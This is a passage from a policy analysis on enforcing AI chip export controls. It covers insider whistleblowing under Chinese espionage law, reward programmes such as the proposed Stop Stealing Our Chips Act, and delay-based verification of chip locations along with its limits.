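Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a person who colludes with an overseas organisation or individual commits espionage by illegally handing over state secrets, or any other documents or data "related to national security or interests". BIS would qualify as a recipient even though it is not a spy agency, and a treaty inspectorate or a newspaper might too. The information does not have to be classified. A prosecutor would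 need to argue that a photograph of smuggled chips relates to national interests, which does not seem hard while China is competing with the United States over these chips.

Analysts and lawyers call China's 2023 anti-espionage law vague and expect it to give the authorities more leeway, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023). Penalties for espionage range from life imprisonment to execution in extreme cases. In May 2023, a 78-year-old American was sentenced to life in prison on spying charges.

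The second law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), requires every citizen to guard state secrets, which can include matters of science, technology and economic development. Officials must first classify the information through a legal procedure, so a private company's list of servers is not automatically a secret, though a state laboratory's may well be. The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", a loosely defined category of information that is not a state secret but still needs protection, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong expand protections over state secrets*. Regulations issued that year impose confidentiality rules on people before, during and after they hold posts that involve secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

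The counterespionage law also gives the security services several ways to stop the technician before she reports, or to find her afterwards:

- With approval from the head of a city-level office, officers may examine her phone and computer (Article 25). After a stricter approval process, they may use "technical investigative measures", which would normally include intercepting communications (Article 37).
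- The Ministry of State Security may stop a citizen from leaving China if she might harm national security once abroad, even if she has done nothing yet (Article 33).
- Employers that the state considers vulnerable to espionage must train and manage their staff accordingly, and must supervise people who have left sensitive jobs until a confidentiality period ends (Article 18).
- Anyone who discovers espionage must report it (Article 16), and the state rewards people who do (Article 9).

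Article 16 also requires the security services to publicise telephone numbers, mailboxes and online platforms for these reports and to keep informants' identities confidential. Clark, Sohn and Rotblat wanted much the same for disarmament, including a legal duty to report and well-advertised ways to do so. But China's citizen reporting system is designed to catch people who talk to foreigners.

The law requires officers to respect human rights, work in pairs when they search or question someone, and finish each session of questioning within 24 hours, but none of these limits would give the technician a defence. It is much less clear how often the state would prosecute someone like her, because the statute doesn't show how often officials use their powers. She can't know either, and the possible penalty is so severe that even a small chance of prosecution could keep her quiet.

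If China joined a treaty on AI training, the other members could ask it to exempt reports to the inspectorate from Article 4, and could check that it had done so by reading the amended law. The exemption would not prove that the technician was safe, but a refusal would suggest that China wanted to remain able to punish people for such reports.

### Twenty insiders

Suppose 20 people know enough to expose a hidden cluster. If each independently has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If fear and surveillance cut each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one reports falls to about 4%, and raising it to 50% would take around 350 insiders.

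Biopreparat suggests that the lower figure is realistic for a determined state. The Soviet Union began building the network in the mid-1970s, and the West first learned of it from Pasechnik in 1989. If 1,000 people understood what the laboratories were for, and each had even a 0.3% chance of telling the West during those years, the chance that none of them would was only 5%.

These calculations assume that insiders decide independently, but they work under the same security officers and have all heard what happened to the last person who talked, so they tend to stay silent together. Suppose that nine out of ten secret clusters are so well guarded that each insider has a 0.2% chance of reporting, while at the tenth, which is badly run, the chance is 18.2%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that 20 insiders expose a given cluster falls from 33% to about 13%, because most of the willing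 informants work at the same cluster, where one report would have been enough. Informants are also least likely to expose the best-guarded clusters, which are probably the most important ones.

Insiders can also encourage each other to report, but only after one of them has reported first. A second report is valuable as confirmation, as Alibek's was.

More insiders also means more people who might turn the informant in. If each of the other 19 has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting her to the security services, the chance that at least one does is 62%. This again assumes independence, and the 5% is only an illustration. An informant can lower that risk by confiding in nobody and taking no photographs, but she will then have less evidence.

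### Getting out, or staying hidden

Raising each person's probability of reporting from 0.2% to 2% would make exposure about eight times as likely, so protection is valuable if it works. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that the United States could offer foreign informants S visas, which it grants to people who help with criminal investigations, and place those in danger in witness protection. They also suggest that an AI whistleblower office could accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Finally, they raise the possibility of an international programme, which would make governments less inclined to break an agreement by increasing their chance of being caught.

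Most of the evidence behind these suggestions comes from places where informing is safer than in a country whose government backs the violation. Of the 30 cases, 73% took place in the United States. Four of the informants received death threats, but they generally had courts and newspapers to turn to.

A visa helps only someone who can leave. China's exit bans can apply before a person has done anything, so the technician would have to leave while she was still above suspicion, perhaps for a holiday or a job abroad, and ask for protection once she arrived. The offer of protection therefore has to be public and believable before she leaves, cover her family, and last. Kamel's fate would discourage potential defectors. Pasechnik's case is more encouraging, but it depended on a government willing to look after him for the rest of his life, while Vanunu had only a newspaper to support him.

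Reporting from abroad also causes delays. Vanunu's information was almost a year old when it appeared. The delay hardly mattered for an underground plutonium plant, which can't be moved, but a company could move its servers within weeks. Even then, a former employee could still describe the building, the suppliers and the people in charge.

Anonymous channels let informants report without having to escape, but reports sent over the internet can be traced. Bryan Lee pointed out in WMD Junction that the Chinese state logs visits to websites, and that computer scientists have traced supposedly anonymised Twitter data back to its source. The technician would be safer using a computer outside China, or giving the message to someone travelling abroad.

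Even if the channel is perfectly secure, a report's contents can reveal who sent it. A photograph of a particular rack, taken on a particular night, might point to the three people on shift. The details that let an inspector check a report also help the security services identify the sender, and a few details may be enough when there are only 20 insiders. The authority could keep those details to itself and use them to decide where to look with satellites or customs records. It could then confront the government with evidence that could have been found without an insider. This is slower, and sometimes the insider's photograph will be the only proof.

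An informant who never worked in China faces much less of this danger. Chips smuggled into China pass through resellers and freight companies in countries whose governments did not order the smuggling, and employees of those companies can report it without committing treason. If a government secretly built a cluster with domestically made chips, few such outsiders would be involved.

### Fabricated, planted and coerced reports

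Asylum and money also attract liars. In November 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi known to American intelligence by the codename Curveball, arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on biological weapons plants mounted on vehicles. The Germans passed his story to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let the Americans question him.

The agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. According to the WMD Commission, the agency's officials saw themselves as merely a "conduit". CIA analysts believed him because his descriptions were technically detailed and fitted what they already suspected. Satellite images that could have exposed his lie showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used, but the analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary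 wall to fool them.

In October 2002 the official US estimate credited the story to several sources, who were Curveball and three others with one report each. American officials had already judged one of the three to be a fabricator, and another later retracted his story. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim about mobile plants to the UN Security Council in February 2003, although *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) documents that some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then. After the invasion, investigators found no such plants, and two trailers that troops had captured were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004. Alwan became a German citizen through an application that German intelligence had started, according to *Citizenship for Iraqi informant 'Curveball' sparks questions* (The Local, 2011).

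Curveball had left Iraq and faced no danger from Saddam, so his position did not make his story more reliable, and neither did its detail. An inspectorate that received a similar story about a hidden cluster would need to question the informant directly and find out whether he could have seen what he described. It should also decide beforehand what observations would count against him, and stick to that decision. If he describes a large data centre at an address with no substantial power supply, the inspectorate should count that against his story rather than conclude that the government has hidden the cables.

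Forged documents pose a similar problem. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about a supposed sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They had misspelled words and forged signatures, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had gone months without trying to authenticate them. Inspectors had also encountered a forgery in 1995, a faxed letter addressed to Kamel. He and a nuclear official agreed that it was fake, and Kamel guessed that Egyptian intelligence had written it. Rotblat had worried that a cheating government would plant false reports to discredit the system, but a rival state may also want to frame an innocent one, and many states would be rivals over AI chips.

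A government that catches an informant can keep her reporting and dictate what she writes, or make her withdraw what she has already reported. In *Report written by General Husayn Kamil Hasan requesting permission to return* (1996), Kamel took back his public statements about overthrowing Saddam. A retraction from someone who is about to put himself in the dictator's hands is worth very little. An authority can agree on a code word with each informant, which she leaves out if someone is forcing her to write. It can also ask for facts that are hard to fake and easy to test from outside, such as a chip's serial number, which it could compare with a registry. (A state that controls the chips might tamper with those too.)

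Inspectors must also be willing to believe an informant who says there is nothing to find. The WMD Commission found that by 2002 American analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no forbidden weapons, and were treating failed searches as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. Kamel had told UNSCOM in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones himself. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that he was largely right.

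## Do rewards and protection bring in useful tips, and would they for chips?

People outside China who report chip smuggling mostly risk their jobs rather than their freedom, and a government can offset that risk with money and legal protection. Szilard, Clark and Sohn wanted to reward informants but had little evidence that it would work, and there is now better evidence from finance.

### How the SEC pays for information

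The main proposal for chips copies a whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Congress created the programme in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act. An informant sends in a tip and swears that it is truthful. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer represents her. SEC staff review the tip and investigate if it looks promising. If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, she can apply for an award of between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by penalties rather than taxes.

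Grunewald gives the example of Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage. In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, it used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. If it had failed, it would not have had enough cash to repay them. Insiders told the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. Two years later, the SEC awarded three anonymous informants a combined $83 million, or 20% of what Merrill paid.

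By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded informants more than $2.2 billion. Since awards are 10% to 30% of the penalties, Grunewald infers that informants had helped the SEC win between $7 billion and $22 billion. IAPS puts the figure at over $6 billion for the past decade. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, which is encouraging for export controls, since most export violations happen abroad.

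Most tips earn no award. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. That is about one recipient for every 530 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure how often tips succeed, because one person can send many tips, most people who collect awards in a given year reported in earlier years, and a tip can be useful without leading to the $1 million penalty required for an award.

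The totals also don't show how much the rewards achieved. The SEC might have found some of these violations anyway, and some informants would have reported them without a reward. Grunewald calls the programme's effect on lawbreaking "understudied", though existing research suggests that it has reduced fraud in financial reporting, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. The effect is hard to measure because a good programme reduces violations but raises the share that the authorities discover, so the number of known cases could rise or fall. IAPS treats the results as tentative and notes that they come from financial firms, which keep detailed records and usually have money to pay a fine. A chip reseller may have neither the records nor the money.

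Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experimental literature, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments conflict on whether payment also "crowds out" moral motives, which would happen if people who were ready to report on principle felt that being paid reduced the moral value of doing so.

### Suing instead of tipping

The US False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private informant sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to Grunewald, these *qui tam* suits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the Act in 2022.

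Congress could authorise such suits against export violators, and Grunewald thinks they could exist alongside a reward programme. They would help an agency as stretched as BIS, because a case could go ahead even if BIS had nobody free to work on it. But the informant and her lawyer would bear much of the burden of proving what the seller knew, and the best evidence may be in an office abroad. It is also unclear whether the suits are constitutional. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that they are not, and the government urged an appeals court to overturn the decision.

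### Thirty famous informants

Beri and Baker studied why people come forward and what happens to them afterwards. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where the sources left some cases unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range for the whole sample.

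At least 26 of the 30 informants seem to have had a moral motive. At least ten bore a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. These cases provide little evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 informants used a legal process that could have paid them.

Informants have reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at the incentives of colleagues who stayed silent, but I doubt anyone can correct for it fully using press interviews.

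This matters less than it might, because an inspector can check a tip whatever the informant's motive. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical informants who could hope for a large payment because they had filed *qui tam* suits. These informants, too, named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, and half reported health problems caused by stress.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 people who reported suffered retaliation. Employers unfairly dismissed at least a fifth of them. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, although it helped the careers of at least five. Before reporting, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. An authority that responds quickly might therefore encourage as many people to report as one that protects them well.

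Only four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the number is low partly because of how they chose their cases, since informants who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous ones.

The same problem makes it impossible to calculate a success rate from the sample. If one agency acts on nine out of ten true tips and another acts on one in a hundred, but each eventually produces 30 famous cases, a researcher who studies only those cases will see 30 successes at both. The sample also can't show which motives lead people to report, because 87% of the employees who kept quiet may have had moral objections too. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they lack cases in which reports failed or were never made. They partly make up for this by following each informant through earlier, unsuccessful attempts.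 Half of the informants first told somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told somebody outside it.

At least 90% of the informants were insiders, compared with 62% in the SEC's own figures, so outside analysts probably matter more than famous cases suggest. Between 20% and 33% of the informants had taken part in the wrongdoing. At least two thirds first reported it within a year of discovering it, which is fast enough for a long-running fraud but slow for a single shipment of servers.

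### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a reward programme at BIS. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 May 2026. The amended text, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), would give the Commerce Department 120 days to set up the programme and a secure website for reports.

Under the bill, both foreigners and Americans could claim awards. Informants would have to draw on their own knowledge or analysis and volunteer the information before BIS learned of it from anyone else. The word "analysis" seems to leave room for outsiders, such as the research firm that found TSMC's work inside a Huawei chip. The bill excludes federal employees doing their jobs and individuals on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. It doesn't expressly exclude people who took part in the violation,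 which is sensible because they often know the most about it.

BIS could pay 10% to 30% of the fine it collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Two or more people who report together would split the award equally. An informant could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but BIS could require her name before paying.

If an employer punished a whistleblower, she could sue in federal court for her old job, double her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. This would help an engineer in California much more than a warehouse worker in Malaysia, because an American court would struggle to make a Malaysian reseller take her back. The Malaysian worker would depend mainly on secrecy, and the bill's confidentiality rules have exceptions. BIS could share her identity with foreign police if it received the assurances the Secretary of Commerce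 thought appropriate, and it might have to disclose her identity to the defendant in a public proceeding.

The U.S. House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which Representative Thomas Kean introduced in November 2025, is more generous to informants in several ways.

| | Senate text, May 2026 | House text, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of awards | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
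| Smallest qualifying fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Updates to the informant | At least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 days |
| Employers who obstruct reports to Commerce | No explicit ban | Explicit ban |
| Employees who have told only their employer | Protection doubtful | Explicit protection |
| Money the fund can carry into the next year | Estimated cost of outstanding awards | At least $100 million, adjusted for inflation |

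The difference between "may" and "must" is probably the most important, because under the Senate text an informant could meet every requirement and still not be entitled to an award. But the House's minimum fine would exclude reports of small diversions from awards. At $25,000 a chip, 20 chips are worth $500,000, so a fine of twice their value would not exceed the $1 million minimum.

The Senate text may not protect employees who have told only their employer. It forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" who reports internally, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that similar wording in the Dodd-Frank Act did not protect people who had reported only internally.

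### The gap in existing law

People who report export violations can already apply for rewards from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, and BIS has encouraged them to do so. But FinCEN's programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations, so according to IAPS it excludes export violations with no clear link to either. IAPS also says the programme pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count.

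*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026) traces part of the gap to a change in the law. Prosecutors used to bring some export cases under an emergency-powers statute that FinCEN's whistleblower programme covers. Since 2018, export controls have had their own statute, which the programme does not cover. The law firm behind the site represents informants and would gain business from the bill, but IAPS describes much the same gap.

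Two recent AI laws protect whistleblowers, but neither covers the sale of a chip in breach of US export controls or pays informants. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Either law might cover an employee who reports that her company hid how much computing power it used to train a model, because both laws use that amount to decide which developers have extra duties.

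The reward bill had not become law by the middle of 2026. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. After the Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent, the House held that bill "at the desk", meaning it had received the bill but not sent it to a committee. In July, Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill. They included the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on the chips themselves, but not the reward bill. Unless both chambers agree on a single text before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the reward bill.

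### What a tip would be worth

Suppose a large American distributor diverts $100 million of AI servers, and an employee reports it. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the shipment, or $200 million. If BIS imposes and collects the full amount, her award would be between $20 million and $60 million.

She can't count on that when she decides whether to report. Her expected award is *p* × *C* × *s*, where *p* is the chance that her tip leads to a fine, *C* is the amount BIS then collects, and *s* is her share. If *p* is 10%, *C* is $200 million and *s* is 20%, her expected award is $4 million. That is still a strong incentive, even for someone with a well-paid career to lose.

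Suppose the violator is a small reseller in Malaysia with $500,000 in the bank and no assets in the United States. The legal maximum is still $200 million, but BIS can collect at most $500,000. With the same *p* and *s*, the employee's expected award falls to $10,000. If she earns $25,000 a year, has an even chance of losing her job, and would need a year to find another, her expected loss is $12,500, so she would do better to keep quiet. She would also get nothing if the reseller dissolved before BIS acted. The true value of *p* is probably lower as well, since Grunewald points out that penalising a company without a US presence may require slow negotiations with a foreign government.

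Beri and Baker suggest paying AI informants a larger share than the SEC does, unless the penalties are big enough to provide the extra incentive. A larger share might persuade an engineer at a rich company to report, but it wouldn't help the reseller's employee, because awards are paid out of collected fines and the reseller's fine would go uncollected.

The example of the large distributor may also be too optimistic. IAPS reports that the median annual total of civil and criminal export penalties since fiscal year 2011 is $29 million, so a single $200 million fine would be about seven times the total for a typical year. The highest annual total was over $1 billion, so very large fines happen, but rarely. An informant could make them more common by supplying evidence that violators acted knowingly, which BIS usually lacks.

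A reseller's employee might still earn a large award if her evidence implicated a richer company. For example, an email showing that an American supplier knew where the servers were going would expose the supplier to a fine it could pay. IAPS and Grunewald both expect the programme to be most useful against such companies. Both note that the major server builders and distributors are typically headquartered in the United States, and that many foreign firms have assets or business there.

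Where there is no richer company to fine, the chips may be the most valuable thing the government can recover. The Senate bill mentions the forfeiture of property in describing the programme's purpose, but it calculates awards from fines alone. A tip that let officials seize $100 million of servers at an airport, stopping the diversion completely, might therefore earn the informant nothing. Congress could fix this by counting the value of forfeited goods towards awards, or by letting BIS pay a fixed sum for information that leads to a seizure.

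### False reports and staged violations

Rewards attract false reports as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A company has less reason to obey the rules if it expects a fine either way, but a false tip that the agency dismisses doesn't have this effect. Beri and Baker's findings also suggest that investigators shouldn't dismiss a tip just because the informant bears a grudge, since at least a third of the informants in their sample did.

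Staff still have to read the false reports. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 40 people and 25,000 tips, each person would have to review more than two every working day. BIS would probably receive fewer tips, since far fewer people handle advanced chips than securities, but it also has less money.

The Senate bill would let BIS bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and would require anyone seeking an award to submit information under penalty of perjury. These rules should discourage people from inventing violations for money. They will do less to stop a reseller who wants to get a competitor into trouble, because he can report anonymously and avoid the perjury rule by not seeking an award.

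Staging a violation to collect the reward rarely makes sense. In Grunewald's example, BIS fines one conspirator $10 million and pays the other between $1 million and $3 million, so together they lose at least $7 million. Using a penniless shell company as the violator doesn't help them, because BIS pays rewards only out of what it collects, the same rule that leaves the reseller's employee with so little.

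An employee could profit by tricking her employer into breaking the rules and then reporting it, because the employer would pay the fine. Grunewald knows of no case of this in other successful programmes. Waiting seems a more realistic temptation. An employee who notices the first illegal shipment might keep quiet until the tenth, when the possible fine is ten times as large. But a colleague might report first, and BIS would consider timeliness when setting her award.

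### Telling the company first

In fiscal year 2021, three quarters of the SEC's informants had first raised the matter internally, according to IAPS. That should reassure businesses, which worry that rewards will lead employees to bypass internal compliance departments that can often stop a violation sooner than a government can. The SEC encourages internal reporting by taking it into account when it rewards people, and it can still pay an employee if her company responds to her complaint by reporting itself.

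The Senate bill lacks that second safeguard. It counts information as original only if Commerce does not know it "from any other source". An employee who warned her managers could lose her award if they then confessed to BIS before she reported. The House text avoids this by making an exception for the person the information first came from. Without the exception, an employee who wants the award has reason to go to BIS before warning her managers.

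Compliance staff and auditors would face the opposite problem, because they could generally claim an award only if they had told the company or their supervisor at least 120 days earlier. The bill waives the wait if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The financial-harm exception makes sense for a bank but fits smuggling badly, because illegal exports mainly harm national security and may be very profitable for everyone involved. A compliance officer who sees servers on a loading dock could still report them the same day, but she might lose her award.

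### Slow answers

Grunewald argues that long delays have made other reward programmes less effective, and that few insiders will risk their careers for a payment that might take a decade to arrive. The Senate bill would give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation. In *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the sponsors promised informants an update every 30 days, but the text that passed requires one every 90 days. The bill would require BIS to finish investigations within a "reasonable" time, but it sets no deadline for paying awards.

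A short deadline also doesn't give BIS more investigators. If BIS already has more leads than it can follow, extra tips may only add to the backlog. IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context that save investigators work. This is plausible for a tip that includes invoices and serial numbers, but staff would first have to find it among the others.

The programme is supposed to pay for its staff out of fines. Under the Senate text, its fund receives fines only from cases that depend on an informant's information or began because of it, so it would stay empty until the first such case led to a paid fine. Until then, BIS would have to cover the costs from its ordinary budget. Grunewald and IAPS both argue that BIS already collects enough in penalties to get the programme started within a year or two, but penalties from BIS's other cases would not go into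 the fund.

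## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance, and how can the check be fooled?

Rewards only help if somebody sees a violation and reports it. A location check can work without a witness. It requires a chip that is switched on and connected to a network, and a verifier with computers at known places around the world. The verifier could be BIS, the chip's manufacturer or an independent company.

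The leading proposal, delay-based verification, is to time a chip's replies. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* made the case for it in 2024. Most of the underlying research comes from cloud computing, where customers worry that a storage company might move their data to another country to save money.

### Registration, challenge and reply

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer stores a secret key inside it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but nobody can use it to forge them. The public key goes into the chip's entry in the registry. Similarly, every mobile phone has its own identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

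Once the chip is running, a landmark server sends it a challenge, a long random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature against the public key. An old reply would contain the wrong number, and the owner can't prepare a correct reply in advance without knowing the next number.

The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, converts it into a maximum distance, and checks that distance against the approved site. Since the server does the timing, the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the chip times the landmark server's reply and proves only that the chip is somewhere in an allowed area. This gives the owner more privacy, but the verifier has to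 trust a measurement made by hardware in the owner's possession.

The comparison is reliable only if the registry is accurate. If a company in Malaysia lawfully resells a chip to one in Thailand and nobody updates the entry, the honest buyer will look like a smuggler. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research centre, therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

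### From milliseconds to kilometres

Let *t* be the round-trip time, *p* the time the chip spends producing its signature, and *v* the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The chip's distance *d* from the landmark cannot exceed

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A cautious verifier sets *p*, the time allowed for processing, to zero, because each millisecond allowed shrinks the circle's radius by about 150 kilometres at vacuum speed. An owner who made the chip sign faster than expected could use the time saved to hide extra distance.

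If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres away, so the reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. It is much easier to show that a chip is outside China than to show that it is at the site on its licence, and IAPS recommends starting with the easier task.

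If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the circle grows to 3,000 kilometres. That rules out Beijing and Shanghai, but not Guangzhou, Shenzhen or most of South-East Asia. The chip might be in Guangzhou, or in the next building with its reply delayed by other network traffic. A reply like this doesn't prove a violation, and on its own it is barely suspicious.

The evidence is one-sided because distance sets only a minimum round-trip time. Detours, congestion, slow equipment and deliberate delay can all make a reply later, but no reply can travel faster than light. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine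 times as far away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel more than 53,000 kilometres each way in 356 milliseconds, so a reply that slow doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

A verifier can choose a slower value of *v* to get smaller circles, at some risk. In an IAPS example, a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real measurements between data centres in the two cities give a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka at the speed of light in fibre. IAPS concludes that the chip can't plausibly be in China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be about 24 milliseconds and the circle's radius 4,848 kilometres, so the verifier couldn't rule China out and would investigate. At vacuum speed, the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would have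 a radius of 1,400 kilometres and just reach Shanghai. IAPS tried the vacuum rule on real data and thinks more than half of honest chips might fail it.

The best remedy is a closer landmark. With a server in Tokyo, the round trip would be so short that the assumed signal speed would hardly matter. IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries, while East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city or subregion. Some places would still be difficult. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark in Gdansk within two thirds of a millisecond to show that it was on the Polish side.

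With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where they all overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate methods that estimate the chip's most likely position from past measurements. These can be more precise, but they assume that network traffic will keep behaving normally, which a dishonest owner can prevent.

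### Finding rented GPUs

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented cloud GPUs to find out whether the machines were where the cloud companies said (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*). They had no more access than any other customer. For landmarks, they used public servers and measuring devices with known coordinates.

In their first attempt, they tried to time messages from a machine in Sofia to 48 landmarks but got results from only 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out nine distant cities, from Sydney to New York, but not Reykjavik.

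They did much better by timing messages to the machine from more places. For a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, 167 landmarks gave a position within 270 kilometres of the declared site. For a much newer B200, 169 landmarks gave a position within 44 kilometres. Both sets of measurements ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The B200 result was tighter mainly because one landmark was close by. The smallest circle for the B200 was 79 kilometres, compared with 298 for the V100.

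One of the 169 landmarks recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, which was impossible because its registered location was much too far away. That location was probably wrong. The measurement was inconsistent with all the others, so Alpay and Alpay could discard it.

An error of 270 kilometres is small enough to distinguish Europe from China, but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad. The more serious limitation is that the landmarks timed an open network port on the host computer, not the GPU inside it. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU separately, by a physical fingerprint, and bind the two measurements in one certificate. This is reasonable evidence if the computer's operator is honest, but a dishonest operator could answer the timing messages in one country and run the fingerprint test in another.

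### Costs and readiness

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed at most several dozen ordinary servers, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep in a data centre. Later IAPS figures, reported by Transformer, assume 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range and add just under $1 million for new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

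Even $12.5 million is less than a thousandth of what the smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would be worth. But that sum covers only software and servers, and investigating chips that fail the check would add to it. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It judges timed checks, backed by physical inspections, to be the most practical form of location verification, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

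Sources disagree about how soon the method could be ready and whether it could work at scale. IAPS estimates six months, according to Transformer, and Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year. Sceptics point out that a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, so the company would only have to update their firmware. A demonstration on H100s has already worked, using rented Google servers as the landmarks. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure and a level of international cooperation that doesn't exist.

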